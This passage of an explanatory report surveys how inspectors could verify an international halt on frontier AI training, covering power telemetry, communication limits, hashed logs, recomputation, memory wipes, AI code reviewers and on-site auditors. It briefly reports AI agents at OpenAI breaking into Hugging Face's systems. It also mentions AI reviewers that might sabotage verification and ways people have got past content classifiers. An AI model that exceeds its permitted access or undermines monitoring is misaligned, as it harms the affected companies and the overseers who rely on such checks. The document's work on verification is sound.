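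They also tried eight ways of disguising the cycle, but only one, varying the amount of work sharply from one step to the next, hid a large share of training. At its best, this hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still caught 87% of the disguised runs and wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 days of honest use. In a test on a very small model, the disguise also increased the computation needed for the same result by 93%.

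That penalty would matter a great deal to someone attempting the largest possible training run, but much less to someone who wanted to pass 10^24 FLOP, since a large data centre could easily supply twice that. A run of this size might also be too small for the meter to detect. In the simulations, training accounted for at least a fifth of the computing load, but a run on 320 chips in a hall of 100,000 would account for about 0.3%.

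These detection rates all come from simulated power data, because measurements from large data centres are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real traces. They point out that batteries could smooth the cycle before it reached the meter. Inspectors would then need a second meter closer to the chips. Legitimate work with a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents, could set off a false alarm.

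Some evidence comes from real hardware, though from much closer to the chip. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and took 10 million readings a second. They distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, and the disguises they tried reduced computing speed by 28% to 69%.

### Limits on communication

Inspectors could make training impractical, rather than try to detect it, by limiting how much data groups of chips can exchange. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal essay, estimates how tight the limit could be without disrupting inference. It uses figures from Google, which had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. For a rack equivalent to 100 H100s, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 KB of text, per second. A limit of 100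 KB per second would allow about five times that much.

Training would suffer badly under that limit. Suppose the racks have to exchange 10 GB of corrections after every step:

| Connection between racks | Speed | Time to send 10 GB |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed cables | 400 GB per second | 0.025 seconds |
| Ordinary network cables | 100 MB per second | 100 seconds |
| Limit suited to text | 100 KB per second | 28 hours |

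Training a strong model takes at least thousands of sequential steps. If connections were limited to 100 KB per second, 1,000 data exchanges alone would take more than three years. Inspectors could enforce this limit by removing the fast cables and attaching simple devices to the remaining ones, without learning anything about the content of the traffic.

The chips inside a rack could still communicate freely because, according to the essay, restricting their dense internal wiring is impractical. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days. Limiting communication between racks could therefore obstruct the largest training runs but could not by itself enforce the draft treaty's threshold. Developers can also train with less communication, and some methods reduce it at least a thousandfold.

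A violator could also split reinforcement learning between sites, running the model through practice tasks on declared chips and adjusting its weights at a small hidden site. The essay assumes that 5% of a country's chips might be hidden, which is plausible given that smuggled chips in China made up an estimated 3% of the world's stock. Its author thinks the communication limits in existing prototypes would then barely slow training.

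*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, takes a more general approach. It defines a property, compartmentalization, which it argues inference has naturally and frontier training necessarily lacks. Presumably this is because a model can answer one customer without any information about the others, while in training, what is learned on one group of chips has to reach the rest. The paper proposes procedures for checking that a data centre's work has this property, and argues that no data centre could pass while carrying out a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to pass.

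If they are right, inspectors would not have to anticipate each new disguise. The essay's author is more doubtful, and sees no reason why training must always involve more communication than inference. The disagreement partly depends on what counts as a training run. If a declared data centre only runs a model on practice tasks and somebody adjusts the weights elsewhere, its work may be as easy to divide into compartments as ordinary inference.

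### Logs that inspectors can check

Telemetry and communication limits reveal little about which model a chip is running. To find out, inspectors need a record of the chip's work and a way to test whether the record is true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the scheme that many later designs are based on.

In Shavit's scheme, built-in software interrupts each chip at random moments, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory, and calculates a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of characters that would change completely if even one number in the copy changed, and nobody can work out the copy from it. The owner keeps the copy while the chip stores the hash, so the owner can't later substitute another model without the inspectors noticing.

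If the owner claims that a chip was only running an existing model, the copy should match that model's weights. If the chip was training a model, the owner has to supply a transcript of the run, with the settings, the data in the order it was used, and versions of the model saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring versions, repeat only the steps between them (called recomputation), and check that the result is close to the later version.

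Inspectors also have to visit some of the chips to confirm that nobody has tampered with the logging. Shavit gives a formula for how many chips they need to visit. The table applies it to 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number sold by the end of 2025. It assumes that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month, and that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

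| Threshold for a forbidden run | Chips to inspect per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 150,000 | 150 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3,000 | 3 |

The formula guarantees this chance only for runs at least twice as large as the threshold. A limit on the largest runs would need only a few inspectors, but the draft treaty's limit would need several times as many as the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

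Shavit's scheme has two serious gaps. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs, and adding them may be impossible. When Shavit proposed the scheme, there was also no proven way to stop an owner from forging a transcript that leads to the same weights, and researchers had already fooled earlier versions of such checks. Shavit suggested that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger could never be sure of passing.

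### Recording traffic instead of memory

More recent designs put the recording equipment on the cables, where inspectors can add it to existing data centres. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps that hash everything entering or leaving a group of machines. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a complete checking system around such taps:

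1. A splitter in each cable sends a copy of the traffic to a tap, which calculates hashes of it.
2. The owner and the foreign verifier both receive the hashes. The owner alone keeps the traffic.
3. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes at random, and the owner brings the matching traffic to a checking facility inside the data centre.
4. Machines in the facility hash the traffic again to confirm that it is genuine. They then run the declared model on the recorded questions and compare the answers with the recorded ones.
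5. A short verdict leaves the facility, and the traffic stays.

The owner fails the check if it can't produce the traffic for a hash or produces something that doesn't match. If the traffic is genuine but the facility can't reproduce the answers, the parties investigate.

The taps are meant to prevent anyone from getting the results of training out of the monitored group unnoticed, since a newly trained model would not produce the same traffic as the declared one. They don't prevent the training itself. This works only if no data can bypass the taps, so guards would have to watch who carries equipment in and out, and inspectors would have to limit hidden signals through radio waves and power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them.

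For inference, the monitored groups could be as small as a few hundred chips. A permitted training run would be harder to record because its chips exchange so much data. Inspectors would need to draw the boundary around the whole run or randomly sample the traffic inside it.

Shavit imagined the checking being done on a small cluster of chips that both sides trusted. Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever agree on such chips, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

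His alternative is to install at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data and do the same calculation, and they release a verdict only if their results match. To corrupt the result without being noticed, someone would have to compromise all three in the same way.

### When the same question gets a different answer

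Recomputation is complicated because a model often gives different outputs for the same input, even with the random choice of words switched off. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

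AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip is handling at once. A different order can slightly change the result, which can change the next word the model produces and therefore the rest of the answer. Training has the same problem, and Shavit notes that two repetitions of the same run gradually diverge.

Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and a violator could hide data among them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that existing prototypes leave about 1% of the output unexplained, and estimates that inspectors would have to get this below 0.01% to make current training methods impractical.

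Cankaya believes that exact repetition is possible if the owner records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. A program can then imitate the original order of additions, even on different hardware. He has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and his program isn't yet efficient. Another approach, which needs less computation, is to test statistically whether the differences are as small as rounding alone would produce, but some data could still be hidden in them.

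Some mismatches would also come from faulty equipment. Cankaya warns that a violator could blame a detected anomaly on a malfunction, and that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. He recommends measuring how often systems malfunction when no one is cheating before governments rely on the checks, and agreeing beforehand how to investigate anomalies.

### Filling the memory

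By checking a log, inspectors can confirm that the declared work took place, but the same machines could also have been doing something else. To rule this out, inspectors could require proof that nothing else is in a chip's memory, or that the chip has no time left for other work.

In a memory wipe, the verifier sends the machine a starting number, which the machine must use to fill its memory with random-looking data. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions. A machine that had kept something else in that space would have to recalculate the missing data or fetch it from elsewhere, so it would reply late. Local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds to respond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. After the test, the owner reloads the approved model.

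The memory wipe has to be almost complete. A rack of 100 chips with 192 GB of memory each holds 19,200 GB, so a hidden 1 GB model would occupy only about 0.005% of it. Cankaya adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet used evidence from the network to show that a reply came from one server's memory rather than its neighbour's.

Wiping may also take too long. The essay's author thinks wipes would have to happen every few minutes to obstruct training reliably, because a violator would need hours to send a new model through a tightly limited connection, and each wipe would erase the progress so far. But Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a group of machines takes tens of minutes and wiping its drives takes hours. On those estimates, a data centre wiped every few minutes would have no time to serve customers. Occasional wipes would still be useful, for example before inspectors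 begin monitoring a group of machines.

Proofs of full occupation would interrupt the service less. Inspectors recompute a sample of the declared work, measure how much processing or memory it needs, and scale this up to the whole data centre. If the declared work accounts for 95% of the capacity, at most 5% remains for anything else. The essay considers 95% a useful target because the remainder would add little to what a violator might already have at hidden sites.

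However, demand for AI services varies during the day, and inspectors cannot tell unused capacity from secretly used capacity in such an account. The owner might have to switch off idle chips under supervision or waste electricity running work on them that inspectors can check. The author first called the feasibility of all these measures an open question, then added a note saying that proofs of memory and recomputation are "probably workable".

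### How many checks are enough

The sample sizes for finding missing chips also apply to misused ones. If an owner misuses 1% of the chips in a data centre and inspectors check 300 at random, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip, because the chance that none of the 300 is misused is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

The calculation assumes that a check never misses. This assumption was reasonable for the chip count, where a chip is either in its place or not, but checks on what a chip is doing are less reliable. If each check detects misuse only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of success, and the inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95%.

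False alarms can be even more harmful. The telemetry classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of windows of honest use. If inspectors used it to check 300 chips once each, they could expect about nine false alarms and at most three correct ones. Random sampling therefore works best with a test that almost never flags an honest owner, which is the main advantage of exact recomputation. Telemetry is more useful for deciding where to look first.

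The right number of checks also depends on the size of the violation. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the 320 chips that could break the draft treaty's limit in 90 days are 0.32% of the total. Inspectors would need about 930 perfect checks for a 95% chance of finding one of them. They could spread these checks over time, since the run lasts for months. With 300 checks a day, they would have a 62% chance of finding one on the first day and a 94% chance by the end of the third. Inspectors don't need to check a large share of the data centre's capacity, provided the checks are reliable and the owner can't predict them.

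### The secrecy objection

AI companies and governments have good reasons to resist these checks. A leading model's weights can fit on a few drives, and a foreign device beside the machines that hold them would be an obvious tool for stealing them. The same machines process customers' conversations and run confidential training methods.

Cankaya's design is meant to let the owner and the verifier check each other's equipment without trusting it. The taps send out only hashes. A glass splitter gives the owner a copy of everything they send, and the owner recalculates each hash to make sure it contains nothing extra. The owner's equipment then receives the signal and resends it at a different time, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the owner hasn't altered the hashes. The splitters are fused glass fibres with no electronics,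 so both sides can inspect them under a microscope.

The checking facility is the most sensitive part, since it handles weights and customer data in readable form on machines that include the verifier's own. Cankaya would keep it inside the owner's data centre, perhaps in as few as three racks, and limit its output to a minimal verdict. A malicious machine could still leak one bit of information each time it failed on purpose, so he wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of failures. The owner also has to be able to reproduce the recorded traffic exactly or store it until the inspectors have finished with it, and a store of customers' conversations would be attractive to thieves.

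Shavit suggests a different compromise for physical inspections, in which the owner could remove the drives from selected servers and send the chips to a neutral site, so that no foreign inspector enters the data centre.

Cryptography may eventually make the checking facility unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, an owner can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data in it. These proofs still take a lot of computing time. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself would normally take about half a second. One chip would need nearly three days to produce a sample of 300 such proofs, which is feasible, but leading models are much larger.

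These measures address data theft more convincingly than they address the wider fear of admitting a rival's hardware. A security agency would have to trust that dozens or thousands of foreign devices in its country's most valuable data centres do only what their designers claim. Cankaya calls his paper a working draft, asks security experts to find its mistakes, and says its analysis of possible attackers is underdeveloped.

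### From designs to working hardware

Two companies are building equipment based on parts of these designs. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The system uses a statistical test to check whether recorded outputs match the declared model. Amodo is also working on memory wipes and power analysis. It says the pilot is under way but gives no detection rates.

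Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up a test site at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that begins with two servers, each with eight H100s. The equipment will check where the chips are, what they are doing, and which model they have loaded. The project's targets include estimating the amount of computation from power readings to within 10%, and detecting when someone moves the chips or sends more data over the network than the rules allow.

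The institute will decide how to attack the system and will not show Lucid the plan in advance. Its attackers will try to falsify power readings, impersonate approved hardware, send data through hidden channels and physically tamper with the machines. The partners have committed to publishing the results even if the system fails. The test is valuable because much of the existing evidence comes from simulations or from researchers attacking their own systems.

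Researchers have made more progress on algorithms than on equipment that could withstand such an attack. Lucid cites a review by Amodo which found that work on securing the recomputation servers, on installing taps reliably and on physical security was not on track. Independent testers had not begun trying to attack recomputation systems.

Lucid's 16 H100s are the maximum that the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. The company describes its system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It says the hardest part is installing so many devices in the network and making sure that each one is in the right place.

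## Inspecting code and research inside declared AI companies

Meters, taps and logs at a declared data centre can help confirm that its chips did the declared work. They reveal much less about whether a permitted training run used a method invented after the halt began, or about what the company's researchers have been working on. To find that out, inspectors would have to read the company's code and other records and talk to its staff.

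Under the draft treaty, a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek could keep serving its existing models, so it would still employ many of the people who know how to build better ones. Scher expects that such companies would have to declare themselves to the verification authority and accept monitoring.

### What there is to read

Each step of a forbidden project tends to leave a record. The project would often begin as a conversation. Someone would then write a proposal, program a first version, try it in small experiments, and set up a larger training run.

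| Record | Contents | What an inspector would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Chats and emails between employees | Talk of work that matches no known project |
| Research documents | Proposals, meeting notes, drafts | Plans for forbidden research |
| Code repository | Every version of every program, with the author and time of each change | A new training algorithm |
| Experiment logs | The settings, chip use and results of each test | A series of small tests comparing a new method with an old one |
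| Training configuration | A file with a run's settings, such as the model's size, the mix of data, and the algorithm that adjusts the weights | Settings that match no approved method |

Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a team that kept none of these records would probably work more slowly. But the cross-checks are weaker than at a chemical plant, because one company keeps all five sets of records and could make them agree.

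Human inspectors would also have far too much to read. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who each complete ten changes a day with the help of AI. If an inspector needed ten minutes for each change, reading them all would take about 200 full-time inspectors. More would be needed to read the messages, documents and experiment logs.

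Outside investigators at an AI company have already faced more material than they could analyse themselves. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three wrote that these agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

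### AI reviewers and their mistakes

Scher would nevertheless have an AI system screen all of a declared company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only possible violations, such as a program containing a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see the company's other secrets. He considers automated methods like this the best way to monitor declared companies. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs and security holes.

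Recent tests of AI code review are discouraging. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five AI models on 150 code samples and scored them with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of real problems a reviewer finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score was 0.847 on artificial examples but 0.066 on real changes to software. A reviewer would score about 0.066 if it found one in 15 problems and one in 15 of its alarms was correct. The models also scored about one-fifteenth as high on large changes as on small ones.

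Other researchers found that models frequently rejected code that met its requirements (*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, 2026). *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) describes a test built from 2,269 real review tasks, in which a programmer revises the code over several rounds, as usually happens in practice. The models in that test also raised many false alarms, and they missed many real problems.

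These results don't carry over directly to a halt. The models were looking for mistakes, and a new training algorithm may be easier to recognise than a subtle bug. The first study also used models such as Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. But Haiku did better than the larger Sonnet, so a more powerful model won't necessarily be a better reviewer. The programmers whose work the models reviewed were also presumably not trying to evade detection, as someone violating a halt might.

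Even a much better reviewer would create a lot of work for inspectors. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 honest changes a day, they would have 100 false alarms to investigate daily. At an hour each, that would take about 13 people working full time.

Missed violations might matter less if a project needed many forbidden changes. If the reviewer missed half of these changes at random, a project that needed ten would have only a 0.1% chance of escaping notice. But the misses probably wouldn't be random, because a disguise that worked once would likely work again.

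Scher adds that users must not be able to trick the reviewer, and that the reviewer must not try to sabotage verification. Rival governments would also distrust a reviewer built by the other side, so each could run its own, and inspectors could investigate anything that either reviewer flagged. This would protect against a single compromised model but cause more false alarms. It might not catch many more violations, since combining several models did not improve the results in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. Inspectors could test a reviewer by secretly giving it examples of forbidden code and counting how many it catches.

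### Auditors inside the company

AI reviewers make so many mistakes that inspections would also need people who can find out what a suspicious piece of code is for. Resident auditors, who are inspectors working at the company full time, could attend meetings, question engineers and follow up on the AI reviewer's findings. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

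Auditors would be most likely to catch a project that many employees knew about, and might miss a small group that kept its work off the company's systems. The auditors' salaries would be small compared with the cost of the hardware, but the company would have to let outsiders see much of what it does.

Outside evaluators have worked inside American AI companies, but their job was to assess risks rather than enforce a halt. Staff from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing.

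METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was rough, partly because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Inspectors under a halt would have a simpler question to answer, namely whether there was any forbidden progress at all, but the company might be trying to mislead them.

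Access to private data can also lead outsiders to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Inspectors enforcing a halt would need much wider access than METR, an outside evaluator, has at Anthropic. Since October, six METR employees have had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's design, including how its parts connect), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A new architecture is one of the main things the inspectors would look for.

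OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the evaluators may see source code and training data and talk to staff. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo Research, one of the four groups, may speak to, and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property.

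The founder of another safety research group told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Auditors who depended on a company's permission in this way would be unlikely to expose a violation that its management wanted to hide.

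Scher also suggests asking five or more employees from different departments to regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This would cost almost nothing, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent violator. It might work better at a company whose staff were uneasy, particularly if signing a false statement were a crime, as it is for American executives who certify their company's accounts.

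### Registered plans and signed records

Auditors could judge a project more easily if they knew its goal beforehand. Under pre-registration, a company would submit each research plan to the verification authority before starting work. If the plan was to reduce the memory needed to serve an existing model, and the experiment logs later showed tests of a new training method, the auditors would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

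Scher expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it would also make violations harder to excuse. Once the rule was in place, forbidden research could go ahead only if the authority had wrongly approved the plan or the company had bypassed registration. Pre-registration would delay research and require companies to disclose their plans. Reviews of medical research can be slow, though Scher thinks automation could make pre-registration much faster. Reviewers could also misjudge where a plan would lead.

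Signed records would prevent a company from secretly rewriting its code history after inspectors became suspicious. Each time an engineer saved a change, the repository could calculate a hash of the new version, sign it with the company's digital key, and send it to the inspectors, who would record the time. The hash would expose any later alteration without revealing the code. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so 10,000 changes a day would produce only about a third of a megabyte of hashes. Scher cites a similar idea from nuclear arms control.

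The first set of records would be especially useful because companies keep many training methods secret, so inspectors couldn't tell from published papers what a company knew before the halt. If every company submitted hashes of all its existing code on the first day, it could later prove that a disputed method predated the halt by revealing the matching file. The hashes wouldn't expose a violator who never put the forbidden code into the repository.

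### Requests to AI models and new training runs

An employee may now ask an AI model to suggest a new training method, write the code and run the tests. This makes research easier to monitor in one respect, because the company can log every request and answer.

Scher would use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to look for restricted research in users' requests and in models' answers and actions. The classifiers might also catch AI agents that start such research without being asked. Many AI companies already use classifiers to detect prohibited uses of their models, so he expects it to be fairly easy to add AI research to what they detect. It would be much harder to prove to inspectors that every request passes through the classifiers. Users might also disguise their requests, and researchers have found ways to get past existing classifiers.

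The main drawback is the loss of privacy. If the classifiers covered only employees' requests, an employee could avoid them by using an ordinary customer account. To prevent this, the company would have to screen its customers' conversations too, although human inspectors would only need to read the ones that a classifier had flagged.

Someone could still develop a new method at a hidden site. They would then probably want to use it for a larger training run, and most large clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore proposes that developers submit the code for training runs on these clusters, at least for runs above a certain size. An automated review would check that every method was either known before the halt or irrelevant to frontier AI.

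Reviewing the code for large training runs is more practical than reviewing all research, because there are far fewer large runs than experiments. The review can't catch the discovery of a new method, or a training run at a hidden site, but it would keep the method out of the largest data centres. Honest developers would face delays and would have to reveal their training code, at least to the automated reviewer.

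Better data can also improve a model without any change to the code. Scher suggests rules that are easier to check than "no better data", such as a limit on the share of training data written by AI systems. Inspectors would then need proof of which data a developer used, and he says the methods for this need more research.

### Finding code that nobody submitted

All of these reviews could miss code that the company never showed the inspectors. Code has no mass, so a material balance can't reveal the omission. But running code on AI chips takes time, and the number of hours each chip can run is fixed.

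Inspectors could require the company to record the exact version of the code, the settings, the number of chips and the running time for every job. They could then compare the total with the time available. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and the month has 30 days:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Jobs with recorded code | 6,800,000 |
| Chips idle or under repair | 300,000 |
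| Unexplained | 100,000 |

Only 1.4% of the time is unexplained, but at 40% of their theoretical speed the chips could perform a lot of computation in that time:

100,000 × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The unexplained chip time could supply 14 times the compute at which a training run would need approval under the draft treaty. To rule out an unapproved run of 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would have to reduce the unexplained time to about 7,000 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the total. They would also need evidence, such as power readings, that chips reported as idle were in fact idle.

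A matching total would not prove that the recorded code was the code that ran. Inspectors could test this by recomputing a random sample of jobs. They would need everything that affected the result, including the data and any other programs the code had loaded. AI agents often write short programs, run them once and delete them. The system would have to record these programs automatically, since no engineer would submit them.

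With accurate logs and enough recomputation, inspectors could become fairly confident that they had a record of all the code that ran on the monitored chips. They still wouldn't know about code the company had written but run only somewhere else. According to Scher, one of the main difficulties with automated code review is proving that every required review takes place.

### A change that helps both serving and training

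Even if inspectors could read all of a company's code, they would have to decide which changes the halt forbids. Suppose an engineer rewrites part of the program that runs a model's forward pass, the calculation that produces an answer. The new version takes 20% less time, so the company can serve 25% more customers with the same chips. This appears to be the sort of work the halt is meant to allow.

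Training also uses the forward pass, which accounts for about a third of the arithmetic in ordinary training. The backward pass accounts for the rest. The table shows how much time the change could save in a 90-day training run. For reinforcement learning, the table assumes that the model spends 80% of the time attempting tasks, which uses only the forward pass.

| Type of training | Time saved | New length of a 90-day run |
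|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, using the new forward pass | 7% | 84 days |
| Ordinary training, after someone speeds up the backward pass in the same way | 20% | 72 days |
| Reinforcement learning, using the new forward pass | 17% | 74 days |

The change would therefore shorten the breakout time by six to 18 days. It would not weaken the treaty's limit on the size of training runs, because the chips would perform the same number of operations in less time. A different change might let a model give equally good answers with 20% fewer operations. The company would save just as much money, but if the same technique worked in training, a developer could build a better model without exceeding the limit.

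A rule based on purpose would permit both changes, since the engineer could truthfully say they were for customers. Forbidding everything that might help training would stop most work on cheaper services. A more practical rule would let the company use such changes for serving but not for training. They could fall under "controlled" research, a category in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty for research that is legal but subject to monitoring.

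Inspectors could partly enforce such a rule by checking whether anyone had written a matching backward pass, which isn't needed to serve customers. They could also check the code of each new training run. An AI reviewer would probably be more reliable at these checks than at judging whether a change "advances frontier AI". But reinforcement learning can use the faster serving program unchanged, and anyone who copied the program could add a backward pass at a hidden site. The rule would limit only how people at monitored sites used the discovery.

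### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) combines several of these measures in a proposal called whole-lab inspection. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Inspectors from the United States and China would each have physical access to the other country's leading AI companies. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and data-centre readings.

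The proposal is for a slowdown, so the inspectors would enforce detailed limits on ongoing development. For example, they could restrict how long AI agents may work on their own. They would look first at the jobs that used the most computing power, and AI systems would help them search the records.

Choussat and Khoja argue that none of this requires new technology. They say most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. If so, a company could give inspectors the data fairly easily, but the inspectors would still have to make sense of it with today's unreliable AI reviewers.

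China has two partial precedents. Its regulators already collect information about companies' algorithms and training data during inspections, according to Compliance Week. Oxford Analytica's *China makes strategic concessions on US chip controls* reports that Beijing has also allowed American officials to inspect Chinese firms in several cities to check compliance with US export controls. But neither precedent involves showing a leading AI company's code to a rival government.

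One objection to these inspections is that inspectors would learn their rival's secrets. American and Russian inspectors could count each other's warheads without seeing the designs, but inspectors looking for a new training method would have to read the code or trust a program to read it for them. If they read it themselves, they would learn how the company builds its models. They might also see work for its country's armed forces, or notice security weaknesses that would help someone steal the weights.

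Choussat and Khoja reply that trade secrets are leaking anyway. Researchers change jobs and publish their findings, and companies share breakthroughs widely among their own staff. A determined state could also bribe or coerce employees, break into networks or tamper with hardware.

Others agree the companies are vulnerable. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US government commission that many American AI developers have little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. Scher thinks that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, and that training methods are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

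But the companies believe they still have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic removed from METR's public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the reasons for the company's faster progress could give others "a roadmap" to speed up. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If they are this cautious with evaluators they chose themselves, they would resist inspectors from a rival state much more strongly.

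Leaks are also less useful to a rival than official access. A spy may get part of a method months late and without the experimental results that show whether it works, while an inspector could read the whole record, including the failed experiments. The country with the better methods would lose more from mutual inspections, which gives it a reason to refuse them.

Some of these secrets would lose commercial value during a halt, because companies could no longer use them to train better models. But they would remain valuable to a government planning to cheat or leave the agreement. Whole-lab inspection could make violations at declared companies easier to detect while making a secret project elsewhere more capable. An AI reviewer that reported only violations would reduce this risk, but the foreign government would have to trust the reviewer instead of its own inspectors.

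The reply about leaks is weaker still for military secrets. Choussat and Khoja discuss companies' trade secrets, and a government that knows its defence work might leak would hardly open it to a rival. It could move that work to separate sites that foreign inspectors may not enter. Those sites would also have chips and researchers, so the rival would have to rely on less revealing checks there, such as power readings and limits on communication.

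## Detecting forbidden algorithm research that needs little hardware

A violator could also avoid the monitored companies and look for better algorithms on a few chips in an ordinary office. How much this threatens a halt depends on how much hardware it takes to discover a useful algorithm. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates from published papers that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models with less computing power than a single server of eight H100 chips provides.

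### What one server can discover

Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, studied Llama 3, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because both developers had described their training in detail. He listed 36 innovations that these models or their predecessors used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP used to train the models in that paper, and noted the combined speed of the chips the researchers used. The table shows five examples.

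| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the experiments | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does part of the Transformer's calculation with less memory | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to divide compute between a larger model and more data | 10^23 | Not reported |
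| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 4 × 10^23 | Not reported |

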